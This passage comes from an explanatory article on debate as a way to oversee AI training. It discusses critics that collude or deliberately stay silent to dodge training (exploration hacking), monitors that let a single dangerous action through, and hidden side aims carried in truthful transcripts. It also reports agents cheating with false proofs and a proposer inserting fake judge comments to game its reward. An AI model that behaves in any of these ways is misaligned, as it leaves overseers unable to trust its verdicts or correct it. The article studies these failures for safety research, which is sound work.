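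Now suppose that the algorithm compares four critiques and all of them are silent. Each earns 0.1, so the mean is 0.1, every advantage is 0, and the critic learns nothing. The proposer may learn nothing either. Suppose it answers 128 twice and 704, the right answer, twice, and the judge accepts 704 with probability 0.9. If the critic exposes the flaw in 128, the four answers earn 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 on average, and training favours 704. If the critic is silent, all four earn 0.9 on average, and training does not favour either answer.

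The critic's speed of learning depends on how often it already exposes the flaw. In the simplest model of learning, a single parameter sets the probability *p* that a critique exposes the flaw, and the average push toward exposure is 0.7*p*(1 − *p*).

| Chance that a critique exposes the flaw | Chance that at least one of four does | Average push toward exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 0.175 |
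| 10% | 34% | 0.063 |
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.0069 |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.00007 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 |

When exposure is rare, the push towards it is small because the algorithm seldom samples an exposing critique. Each one it does sample has a large effect, with an advantage of 0.525 when the other three critiques in the group are silent. A critic that speaks one time in a hundred will therefore tend to speak more often as training continues, but one that never speaks will stay silent indefinitely.

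Exploration hacking is a model's deliberate use of this gap. To keep its silence from being trained away, the critic has to know which critiques training would reinforce and avoid writing them, even when that means losing debates it could have won. It also has to be extremely consistent. If it slips only once in 10,000 critiques, it will still expose about four flaws over 10,000 groups of four, and training will strongly reinforce each of those critiques. The behavior is also likely to generalize, because a model that learns to point out a hidden assumption in one problem may start doing so in others.

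A critic could collude more easily if it withheld criticism only on the few questions connected with its outside aim. It would still earn good rewards by exposing flaws everywhere else. Its average performance would look good, so the developer would have no obvious reason to examine the rare cases where it stayed silent.

Rewards stay flat whether a critic lacks the skill to find a flaw or is hiding that skill (exploration hacking), and more training of the same kind doesn't help in either case. The developer needs to add the missing critiques to the training data, for instance by having people or a different model write them. An honest but unskilled critic should then improve. A critic that is exploration hacking may also improve on the problems those examples cover, but it could still hold back on problems unlike them.

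### Starting with models that do not collude

In Google DeepMind's case for debate training, Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that debate gives an accurate reward only if both debaters try as hard as they can to win. They therefore plan to start with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude, and then train them in a way that "locally precludes collusion".

The paper does not define "locally", but the calculation above suggests a reading. Suppose the critic starts out exposing most of the flaws it sees. A critique that leaves one out earns less than the critiques that mention it, so each small step toward silence lowers the reward and the next update reverses it. The argument concerns only policies close to the current one. This pressure would not apply to two debaters that were both already silent, but if training begins far from silence, no path of steadily increasing reward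 leads there.

This seems the most convincing argument for debate training, because it doesn't require proving what an arbitrary superintelligence would do. It does require that the starting model has no outside aim strong enough to matter, and that true objections earn more reward than silence in practice. When the judge doesn't understand an objection, training will push an honest critic toward silence, even if the critic isn't misaligned.

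The starting condition also has to last through training, and Kenton and colleagues worry that mistakes in the reward could cause misalignment. For example, a coding agent might find that it can change the tests meant to check its program. If this earns a high reward often enough, the agent may learn more generally that the ends justify the means. Kenton and colleagues see preventing such lessons as the main purpose of debate, ahead of training models directly on examples of honesty.

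The two halves of the argument support each other. An accurate reward keeps the models from becoming misaligned, and models that are not misaligned argue hard enough to keep the reward accurate. A failure in one half can therefore damage the other. If the critic misses a type of cheating, training reinforces it in the proposer. When one model plays both parts, this training changes the critic too, and a model that has learned to cheat on tests might be less likely to report cheating. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, eventually finds flaws in it unless something in the process prevents this. The critic is supposed to prevent it, but if the critic stops objecting, the proposer is optimized against a fixed judge with no such safeguard.

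Kenton and colleagues recommend training models with debate, then checking the finished models by occasionally running a full debate on their work. The earlier training gives some reason to expect the critic to point out flaws, but less when the work is unlike anything in training, which is often when a check is most needed.

Buhl and colleagues ask for more in their sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. They list what would have to accompany debate for it to solve *outer alignment*, the problem of choosing a training objective that really rewards the behaviour people want:

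- *Exploration guarantees.* The developer needs grounds for believing that training has tried the strategies that matter, so that no much better way of arguing remains unexplored. A critic that is exploration hacking violates this condition.
- *A solution to obfuscated arguments.* A dishonest debater can make an argument so large and tangled that the opponent believes it contains an error but cannot say where. The opponent then loses, although it is right and trying its best.
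- *Good human input.* The judge's standards ultimately come from people, and debate cannot correct for people who give it the wrong standards.

Google DeepMind's argument covers the start of training and the direction of each update, but the safety case is about the model that training finally produces. A model can start honest, improve with every update and still end up a much weaker critic than it could be. Exploration guarantees are meant to rule this out, but nobody yet has a general method for providing them. Without one, a developer who sees the critic's reward level off can't tell whether the critic has reached its limit or is holding back.

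Only the second condition in the list concerns a critic that is trying to win. A protocol in which honest debaters always win would meet that condition completely, but we could still learn little from two debaters that are not competing.

### Frequent errors and rare disasters

A model trained on a good objective may not pursue it, which is the problem of *inner alignment*. To address this, Buhl and colleagues rely on training that continues during use and on a setting that can tolerate some errors, so their safety case only needs the agent to be mostly honest. Their example is an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research by producing false results. One false result wastes time, but researchers can repeat the experiment, and further training can make the next false result less likely.

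An agent that could do irreparable harm in a single action is a much harder case, even if it misbehaves far less often. If a developer runs debates on 3,000 randomly chosen actions and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 action in 1,000 is bad, assuming that the debates catch every bad action. Over 100,000 actions, that allows up to 100 bad ones. The developer can tolerate this if each wastes a day's work. But if one bad action is enough for a disaster, and the developer wants the total risk over those 100,000 actions to be below 1 per cent, the rate has to be under 1 in 10 million. Showing this by the same method would take about 30 million debates, none of which found a bad action.

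Even that many debates would help only if the sampled actions resembled the dangerous one. A model with an outside aim has no reason to spread its bad actions evenly. It could act honestly in ordinary cases and dishonestly only when the stakes were high, so even a large sample of ordinary actions would contain no evidence of the dishonest ones. Continued training would also come too late here, because it corrects a mistake only after it has happened.

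The developer could run a debate before every high-stakes action. Researchers in AI control, who study how to use models safely without assuming that they are trustworthy, call this kind of arrangement *untrusted monitoring*, in which a model that may itself be misaligned checks another model's actions. Collusion is then the central worry. A critic that stays silent in one of 1,000 ordinary training debates does little damage, since the other 999 verdicts are still sound, but a monitor that stays silent once may have let through the only action that mattered. The incentives are also worse, because *G* is likely to be largest on such occasions, while the reward for winning the debate is still 1.

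If debate improves average accuracy over thousands of questions in a training run, the developer has good evidence that the debaters are not colluding most of the time, but very little evidence about whether they would collude on one question in 10 million.

### A correct verdict with a second purpose

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study an outside aim that, unlike those discussed so far, does not require a wrong verdict. A debater can usually win with accurate statements in many ways, since it can choose which true points to present and how to present them. It can use these choices to affect what the judge, or a later reader, learns about some unrelated matter.

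Holland and colleagues write what the debater tries to maximise as

U = Φ + λΨ

where Φ is its success in the debate, Ψ is its success at the second aim, and λ is how much it cares about the latter. They limit the debater to strategies that keep Φ above some acceptable level and ask how large Ψ can become. Their example of a second aim is revealing information about a hidden fact that has no bearing on the question under debate.

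They find that the debater can do this in an established theoretical version of debate, in which the opponent can challenge any step and the judge checks the disputed one. Small deviations reveal a little information without putting the win at risk, as large ones would. The total revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, until the transcript contains everything there was to learn about the hidden fact. Requiring each statement to be accurate and the verdict to be correct does not prevent this.

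Their analysis is of one debater acting alone, so by itself it does not describe collusion. But it helps explain how two debaters with opposed rewards could still have something to gain together. Write the debaters as A and B, and suppose both value their second aims at λ. Their rewards, Φ_A and Φ_B, always add up to 1, but what they care about adds up to

U_A + U_B = 1 + λ(Ψ_A + Ψ_B)

and this total depends on what they do. If both debaters want the same information to reach a later reader, each can try to win the debate in earnest while both help the second aim along. Neither has to sacrifice any reward, so the critic's condition from earlier, that *G* be above 1, no longer applies. Any positive λ is enough.

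The opponent would also struggle to prevent this, even if it doesn't share the aim, because it cannot win by objecting to statements that are true and relevant. Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also look for consistent deviations across several rounds. This narrows the available strategies but gives the judge more work, and they do not claim that it keeps every kind of hidden information out of the transcript.

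The result is a theorem about an idealised debate between computing machines. It shows that debaters can pursue a second aim while the verdicts stay correct, but it offers no evidence that current language models have such an aim or would pursue it this way if they did. The problem also arises outside debate, since a single model explaining its answer has the same freedom to choose its words. If a developer discards the transcript and keeps only the reward, as Google DeepMind plans to, the transcript's effect on later readers is less of a concern, though it could still influence the judge before it is discarded.

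### What agents have done outside debate

In the incident that Rose and colleagues cite, OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later investigated the agents' behaviour and collaboration. The incident shows that agents can act together in ways that harm others, so it is unsafe to assume that a starting model is free of such tendencies. However, those agents were not debating before a judge, so the incident does not show that debaters with opposed rewards would collude.

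A Google DeepMind study, described in *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026), produced a more mixed result. Researchers had 100 agents, all powered by Gemini 3.1 Pro, work on 71 mathematical problems. The agents could exchange messages and read one another's completed proofs. They were instructed not to cheat, but after they had correctly solved 37 problems, one agent found a way to get false proofs accepted. The method spread within about 27 minutes, and agents used it to claim the remaining 34 problems.

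About 9 per cent of the agents cheated, and another 5 per cent joined them after first following the rules. About 24 per cent reported the cheating, although nobody had instructed them to, so more agents objected than cheated. The remaining 62 per cent never learned of it.

These agents all ran on the same model but made different choices. This is evidence that copies of a current model won't automatically choose alike, and so that a proposer can't count on its critic to stay silent. However, the agents had seen different things. One came across the false proofs after losing a difficult problem to another agent, while others learned of the method through messages that encouraged them to use it. Two debaters reading the same transcript in the same few minutes have much less to make them choose differently.

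The reward structure in this study was closer to debate than the shared reward described earlier was. An accepted proof locked the problem for everyone else, so cheats took problems away from honest agents. This competition gave agents a motive to report one another, but it also drove some of them to cheat. They saw false proofs succeeding, feared losing the remaining problems, and began to treat the automated checks as the real rules. A proposer facing a weak judge is under similar pressure.

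The agents that objected sent warnings, filed reports and suggested better checks, but they could not remove a false proof or reopen a problem, and nobody was monitoring the reports as they came in. A critic in a debate has more influence because the judge reads its objection before deciding on the reward. In a debate, the objection that went unanswered in the DeepMind study would have lost the cheating agent its points, provided the judge understood it.

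Two of the agents also gave up their own chances in order to object. One stopped working until someone restored the integrity of the system, and another filed its report and left. Neither was simply maximising its score. If models care about things other than reward, some of them may care about getting the right answer, and for such a critic *G* is negative. An agreement bonus *b* then has to exceed

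0.7(1 − *G*)

before silence becomes the better choice. With *G* at −0.5, the bonus has to be above 1.05 instead of 0.7. A critic like this would expose the flaw in 128 even under some reward rules that favour keeping quiet, though a developer would need to know that it behaves this way when the stakes are high as well as on mathematical problems.

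## Blind spots that proposer, critic and judge share

A critic that aims for the right answer may expose a flaw even when staying silent would earn a higher reward, but only if it detects the flaw. If it shares the proposer's assumption that letter 9 always comes first, it will find nothing wrong with the solution and honestly approve 128. This is most likely when the two are copies of one model, because the same weights produce the assumption and check the solution. Models from different companies can share blind spots too, since developers train them in similar ways.

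Suppose the proposer and the critic each miss hidden assumptions 20 per cent of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss the same one in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, of cases. If the misses are fully correlated, both miss it in 20 per cent of cases and the critic might as well not be there. In general,

both miss = 0.04 + 0.16φ

where φ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

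The judge needs the critic only when the proposer has missed something. If the critic misses 20 per cent of hidden assumptions overall, it will miss those that got past this proposer with probability 0.2 + 0.8φ, which is 60 per cent when φ is 0.5. A developer who tested the critic only on errors that people had planted could badly overestimate how much it would help.

### How alike models' mistakes are

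Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were unrelated. If two models each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right, then by chance both are right 64 per cent of the time and both pick the same wrong option about 1.3 per cent of the time, so chance agreement is 65.3 per cent. If they agree on 75 per cent of the questions, CAPA is about 0.28. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as partly agreeing.

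CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement. This is usually sensible, but it can miss an assumption that both debaters share. For example, CAPA would count debaters defending 128 and 127 as disagreeing, even though both assume that letter 9 is on top of the pile.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models like themselves. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice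 versions of the questions (51 per cent against 41).

A judge can do this even without favoring a familiar style. If it would give a wrong answer itself, it will mark that answer as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) isolated this effect by using one model's answers as the key for grading others. The grades were too high for models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, and too low for stronger ones. An older model that judges its own successor, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect to happen, may therefore reward the mistakes its successor tends to make.

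Similarity also limits what a strong model can learn from a weak one. Burns and colleagues explained weak-to-strong generalization by saying that weak labels bring out knowledge the strong model already has. Goel and colleagues found that the strong model also picks up knowledge it lacked. They trained 12 pairs of small models on 15 language tasks and looked at questions that the weak model got right but the strong model got wrong even after training on correct labels. When trained on the weak model's labels instead, the strong model answered 42.2 per cent of these questions correctly. The gains from training were larger on tasks where the two models' mistakes differed more. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy.

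This changes the ceiling used to calculate the performance gap recovered. On average, the supervisors scored 79.2 per cent, the students 82.5 and the usual ceiling 86.3, so the students recovered about 46 per cent of the gap. A student that combined everything the two models knew would have scored 89.2, and against that ceiling the students recovered only 33 per cent.

The most worrying result is that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend. The evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice tests, so it is a weaker guide to long arguments or research plans.

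### Whether the trend holds up

Kim and colleagues independently found the same trend. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Two models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options attract almost every model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated the appeal of each wrong answer from other models' behaviour, then measured how much more often a given pair agreed on it. Pairs among their 38 models still tended to share more errors than this appeal predicts. For oversight, the correction can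 hide part of the problem, because an error that every model makes gets past the critic just as easily as one that only the proposer and critic share.

Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to pick models that fail differently. They compressed pairs of models' responses to unrelated prompts together, because texts that share patterns compress better that way. Excess shared errors were 0.167 of the possible maximum for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Comparing the meaning of the responses did not separate the pairs this way. But the compression measure is only a weak guide to any particular pair, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 after controls for meaning and accuracy.

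Two studies from 2026 asked how many independent opinions a panel of judges really contains. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of φ, then

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between them was 0.391, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456, which is discouraging for critics that work by reasoning.

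Convention may explain some of these errors, because the correct label was whatever most of 100 people chose. In about half of the cases where all nine models were wrong, they saw a contradiction where most people did not. But Kohli also found that the same models amounted to about two effective votes when they chose the better of two chatbot responses, and convention is a less obvious explanation there.

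*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a lower average correlation of 0.21, which makes ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the accurate frontier models in the study, including models from different providers. This supports the trend Goel and colleagues described, although the amount of correlation depends on the models and the task.

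### What a critic from another family adds

Changing the critic's developer reduces the correlation less than one might hope. Kohli's judges had an average correlation of about 0.44 with another model from their own family and 0.39 with models from other families. The three most correlated pairs all crossed company lines, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top (0.60). If these correlations applied to the proposer and critic who each miss 20 per cent of flaws, the results would be:

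| Correlation between misses | Both miss the flaw | Critic misses what the proposer missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 20% |
| 0.21 (average in Hossain and colleagues) | 7% | 37% |
| 0.39 (different families in Kohli) | 10% | 51% |
| 0.44 (same family in Kohli) | 11% | 55% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% | 100% |

The same-family figure comes from different models by one developer. Two copies of a single model probably share more blind spots, so replacing one copy with a different model may help more than the table suggests.

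Direct tests of how well models check solutions are more encouraging. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues had models mark solutions as correct or incorrect, then measured how much more accurate the accepted solutions were than the full set. The improvement was largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own solutions. As models became better at solving problems, they accepted more wrong solutions from their own family but slightly fewer from other families. So even if strong models' mistakes are growing more alike, strong models may still be getting better at catching errors by models from other families.

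One reason self-checking adds little is that recent models already do it. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96 per cent of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for older model families. Any error that remains after such a check is one the model has already missed once. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about audio recordings, also found that some of the best critics were worse at critiquing their own reasoning than that of other models.

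In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, a model from another developer, found 56.7 per cent. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so its advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

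About 52 per cent of the errors found by at least one of two Claude sessions were found by both. For Claude and the strongest outside reviewer, the overlap was about 41 per cent. Even the same model finds different errors on a second attempt, and switching models adds somewhat more variety. These numbers need confirmation, because Song had to discard one run of uncertain origin and kept no raw output for the other Claude reviews.

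### A weaker stranger or a stronger relative

A different critic is worth having only if it is good enough. Let *p* and *q* be the shares of flaws that the proposer and the critic miss. The critic then misses

*q* + φ√(*q*(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)/*p*)

of the flaws that the proposer missed. With *p* at 20 per cent, the same-family critic in the table misses 55 per cent of them. A critic whose errors were fully independent could miss 55 per cent of all flaws and still be just as useful. At the cross-family correlation of 0.39, a different critic can miss only about 23 per cent, so it has to be almost as capable as the critic it replaces.

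The largest relevant experiment had similar results. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, formed 48 pairs from 12 open models. In each pair, one model answered a question and the other reviewed the answer and wrote the final version, then they swapped roles. The final versions beat the stronger model working alone in only 9 of 96 arrangements. In eight of these, the reviewer was the weaker model, but usually by no more than 7 percentage points. When the reviewer was weaker by 14 points or more, it made the answers significantly worse in 10 of 13 cases.

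When the models worked alone, the weaker one was right and the stronger one wrong on an average of 7.5 per cent of all questions. But reviewers often got questions wrong after reading the other model's answer, even when they could answer them correctly alone. On questions that only the reviewer would have answered correctly by itself, the final answer was right 40 per cent of the time with a stronger reviewer and 17 per cent with a weaker one. For example, Qwen3-8B correctly counted 11 primes up to 31 when it worked alone, but as a reviewer it copied a list that stopped at 29 and approved the answer 10.

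The proposer's text creates this blind spot in a critic that could otherwise catch the error. An obvious precaution is to have the critic solve the problem before it reads the solution. In a smaller test, asking for this within the same prompt did not help, perhaps because the solution was already in view. Collecting two separate answers and having a small program choose between them worked better, and beat the stronger model by 1.2 points on average. However, the program had learned from questions with known answers. Critics rewarded for finding errors may be less deferential, but Zhang and Shrestha did not test them.

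Other tests show that how well one model can check another depends on the task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how improbable one model's answer was according to another model. Qwen2.5-7B assigned a wrong answer from OLMo-3 7B a lower probability than a right one about 90 per cent of the time, while a standard measure of OLMo's own uncertainty did no better than guessing. Qwen was the more accurate of the two, but across the paper's model pairs on this multiple-choice test, a larger gap in ability did not improve the signal. A stronger checker did help on a test of factual recall without answer options. In difficult mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker checker than GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked nearly every step correct, whichever model had written it.

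None of these experiments trained a weaker, unrelated model and a stronger, related one as rival critics in a debate. Their results support using an unrelated critic of similar strength, but give little reason to replace a strong critic with a much weaker one just because the weaker one is unrelated.

A critic from another model family requires extra computation and training. In Zhang and Shrestha's experiment, review used 2.6 to 2.8 times as much computation as the stronger model alone, partly because the reviewer had to read the whole answer. Any debate adds computation, but mixing families also means training and running a second model. When one model plays both parts, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the critic improves along with the proposer. A separate critic needs its own training to keep up, and a developer that rents a competitor's model may be unable to train it.

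### When a different reward helps and when it does not

If the critic finds the order 5-9-2 but leaves it out because omitting it is rewarded more, the developer can fix this by raising the reward for reporting it. A larger reward doesn't help if the critic never finds the order, because training can only reinforce critiques that the critic sometimes writes.

A critic that uses a different model from the proposer may help in both situations. It might not share the assumption about letter 9, and it has less basis than a copy of the proposer would for predicting that the proposer will return a favour. Neither benefit is certain, because models from two companies can have the same blind spot, and two models trained on the same flawed reward could acquire the same aims.

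The developer should also be careful about how much weight to give a second critic's silence. In the earlier example, an honest critic's silence raised the probability that an answer was right from 50 to 83 per cent. If a second, equally good critic also finds nothing, the probability rises to 96 per cent when the two critics' misses are independent, but only to 91 per cent when their misses have a correlation of 0.39. If both critics have exactly the same blind spots, it stays at 83 per cent.

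## What happened when models were tested and trained on debate verdicts

A judge can learn something from a critic's silence only if the critic would have objected to a flaw and the judge would have listened. Researchers can test both conditions on questions with known answers by hiding the answers from the judge and comparing them with the verdicts afterwards.

In the first tests, in 2022, human debaters argued over reading-comprehension questions for one or two turns. This did not make their judges significantly more accurate, according to Kenton and colleagues. A year later, Michael and colleagues got better results with skilled human debaters, but not with GPT-4 as the debater. Khan and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that AI debaters helped judges who could not see the text the questions were about.

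Hiding the text from the judge makes debate partly a way of retrieving evidence, and Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, a 2024 study also led by Kenton, found smaller and more mixed gains on tasks such as maths and coding, where nothing was hidden. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, from the same year, Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters instead of only prompting them. They assigned each debater one of two answers, the wrong one half the time, so the experiment couldn't show whether a proposer that chooses its own answers would learn to give better ones.

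### Adding a critic without training it

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposer's answer, and the critic could agree or disagree with that answer. They compared debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer unopposed.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, because ordinary accuracy flatters a judge that approves everything. F1 is calculated separately for right and wrong answers:

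F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the average of the judge's F1 scores for right and wrong answers. If 75 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 75 per cent. But its F1 is 0.86 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked for itself in consultancy | Judge checked for itself in debate |
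|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns come from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict. The two small changes in macro-F1 could be due to chance. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B depends partly on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better in consultancy and the gain fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more robust estimate.

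Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairings where it did not help, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge. In every pairing, a model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone wasn't enough. The judges in the unsuccessful pairings also checked less themselves once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead of testing the claims. Because these problems occurred together and there were only five pairings, it is impossible to say which matters more.

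Where debate did help, it mainly made the judges better at rejecting wrong answers. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and they rejected right answers about as often as before. A single critique was enough, since removing the later replies left 94 to 99 per cent of the verdicts unchanged.

All the judges were AI models, so the experiment does not show how well people would use the same critiques.

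In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 with debate was within 3 points of the critic's own. A judge that depends so heavily on its critic probably has little protection when the critic accepts a wrong answer. Nobody had trained the critics in this experiment to attack, and they accepted wrong answers more often than they invented objections. The judge cannot distinguish wrongly accepting an answer from collusion.

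### Selecting for persuasion

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, wanted to estimate what training might do without actually training a model. For each of 28 difficult problems, the group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge then scored each solution alongside each of its critiques. Selecting the solutions with the highest scores imitates the effect of training the proposer, and selecting the critiques that lower the score most imitates the effect of training the critic.

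The strength of this selection depends on *n*, the number of candidates in each draw from the pool, of which only the best is kept. A candidate ranked *r*, counting from the worst of 50, comes out on top with probability

(*r*/50)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/50)ⁿ

The very best candidate has a 2 per cent chance when *n* is 1 and about an 18 per cent chance when *n* is 10.

On programming problems, selecting solutions only for the judge's approval made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this, even when the researchers did not select the critiques. Letting the proposer reply further improved accuracy on programming problems and grid puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. Giving the proposer more room to think worked better on proofs than adding a debate.

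Selecting the most persuasive critiques made no measurable difference on average, but it had opposite effects on different problems. On five of the ten programming problems, accuracy improved because the stronger critiques more often included a concrete input that made the program fail. The order 5-9-2 in the office problem is a counterexample of this kind. On a sixth programming problem, even the strongest critic couldn't find a counterexample, and selecting for persuasiveness made the results worse. Pressure to persuade the judge seems to help when a critic can find a counterexample, but when it can't, the pressure favours critiques that are merely insistent.

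The sample is too small to show that strengthening the critic is useless, and Arcadia Alignment does not claim otherwise. The experiment also can't show whether a critic would choose to protect a wrong answer, because the critic was not allowed to concede.

### Training the proposer and the critic together

Selection can choose only among answers that a model already gives, but training can, over many updates, lead the model to answers it would almost never have given before, including ones that exploit the judge. The training experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind is important mainly for this reason.

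They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both proposer and critic, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the fixed judge. The problems resembled those of the AIME, and they reserved half of them for testing. After reading the solution and the critique, the judge gave eight separate verdicts on whether the proposer's final answer was right. The proposer earned *r*, the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic earned 1 − *r*. The critic also lost some reward if its critique exceeded a word limit, so the two rewards didn't always add up to 1. Each training step sampled either several solutions to one problem or several critiques of one solution. Sampling several critiques of one solution makes it possible to compare those that mention a flaw with those that don't.

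For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained models on the judge's verdicts without a critic and on the answer key. The key played no part in the debate rewards, but they used it to follow how well the judge was doing. Their measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0.

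The proposer's reward and the MCC together reveal which way a judge is being misled. Suppose that 75 of 100 answers are right:

| What the critic does | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Proposer's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out real flaws | 70 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Stays silent about most flaws | 74 of 75 | 22 of 25 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Talks the judge out of right answers | 30 of 75 | 2 of 25 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

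If debaters learned to collude on a large scale, the proposer's reward would rise while the MCC fell. Kenton and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained without a critic. With a critic, the reward rose less and the MCC stayed stable for much longer. These results show no sign of widespread collusion, although an average could easily hide a few cases.

Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without a critic, the gain of two percentage points mentioned earlier. Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to what happened after the peak, when accuracy fell in the runs without a critic but held up in the debate runs. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so it helps if training for too long doesn't reduce accuracy much.

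The experiment comprised only three runs without a critic, four with one, and one on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They also used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower learning could by itself have delayed the judge hacking. Running the no-critic version at the lower rate would show how much of the delay the critic caused.

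But the proposers did behave differently, and it is hard to attribute all of the difference to the learning rate. Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or from a critic. It did this in about 90 per cent of its solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60 per cent. Its solution to the office problem contains several such comments, including a claim that the critic can't find any flaws, even though that run had no critic. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

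In the debate runs, the proposer did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In one published transcript, the proposer was looking for the minimum of an expression, which required three positive numbers that were the roots of a cubic equation. It assumed that a certain limiting value was attainable. The critic replied in fewer than 100 words that the equation had only one real root at this value, so the three numbers did not exist. The judge checked this claim, found it true, and rejected the answer.

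A steady win rate in training can mean that both debaters are improving or that neither is. To find out which, Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics from different stages of training. The proposer kept improving against a given critic for about the first 40 per cent of training, but the critic improved against a given proposer for only about the first quarter. Neither clearly improved beyond those points.

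### Critics that attack too much

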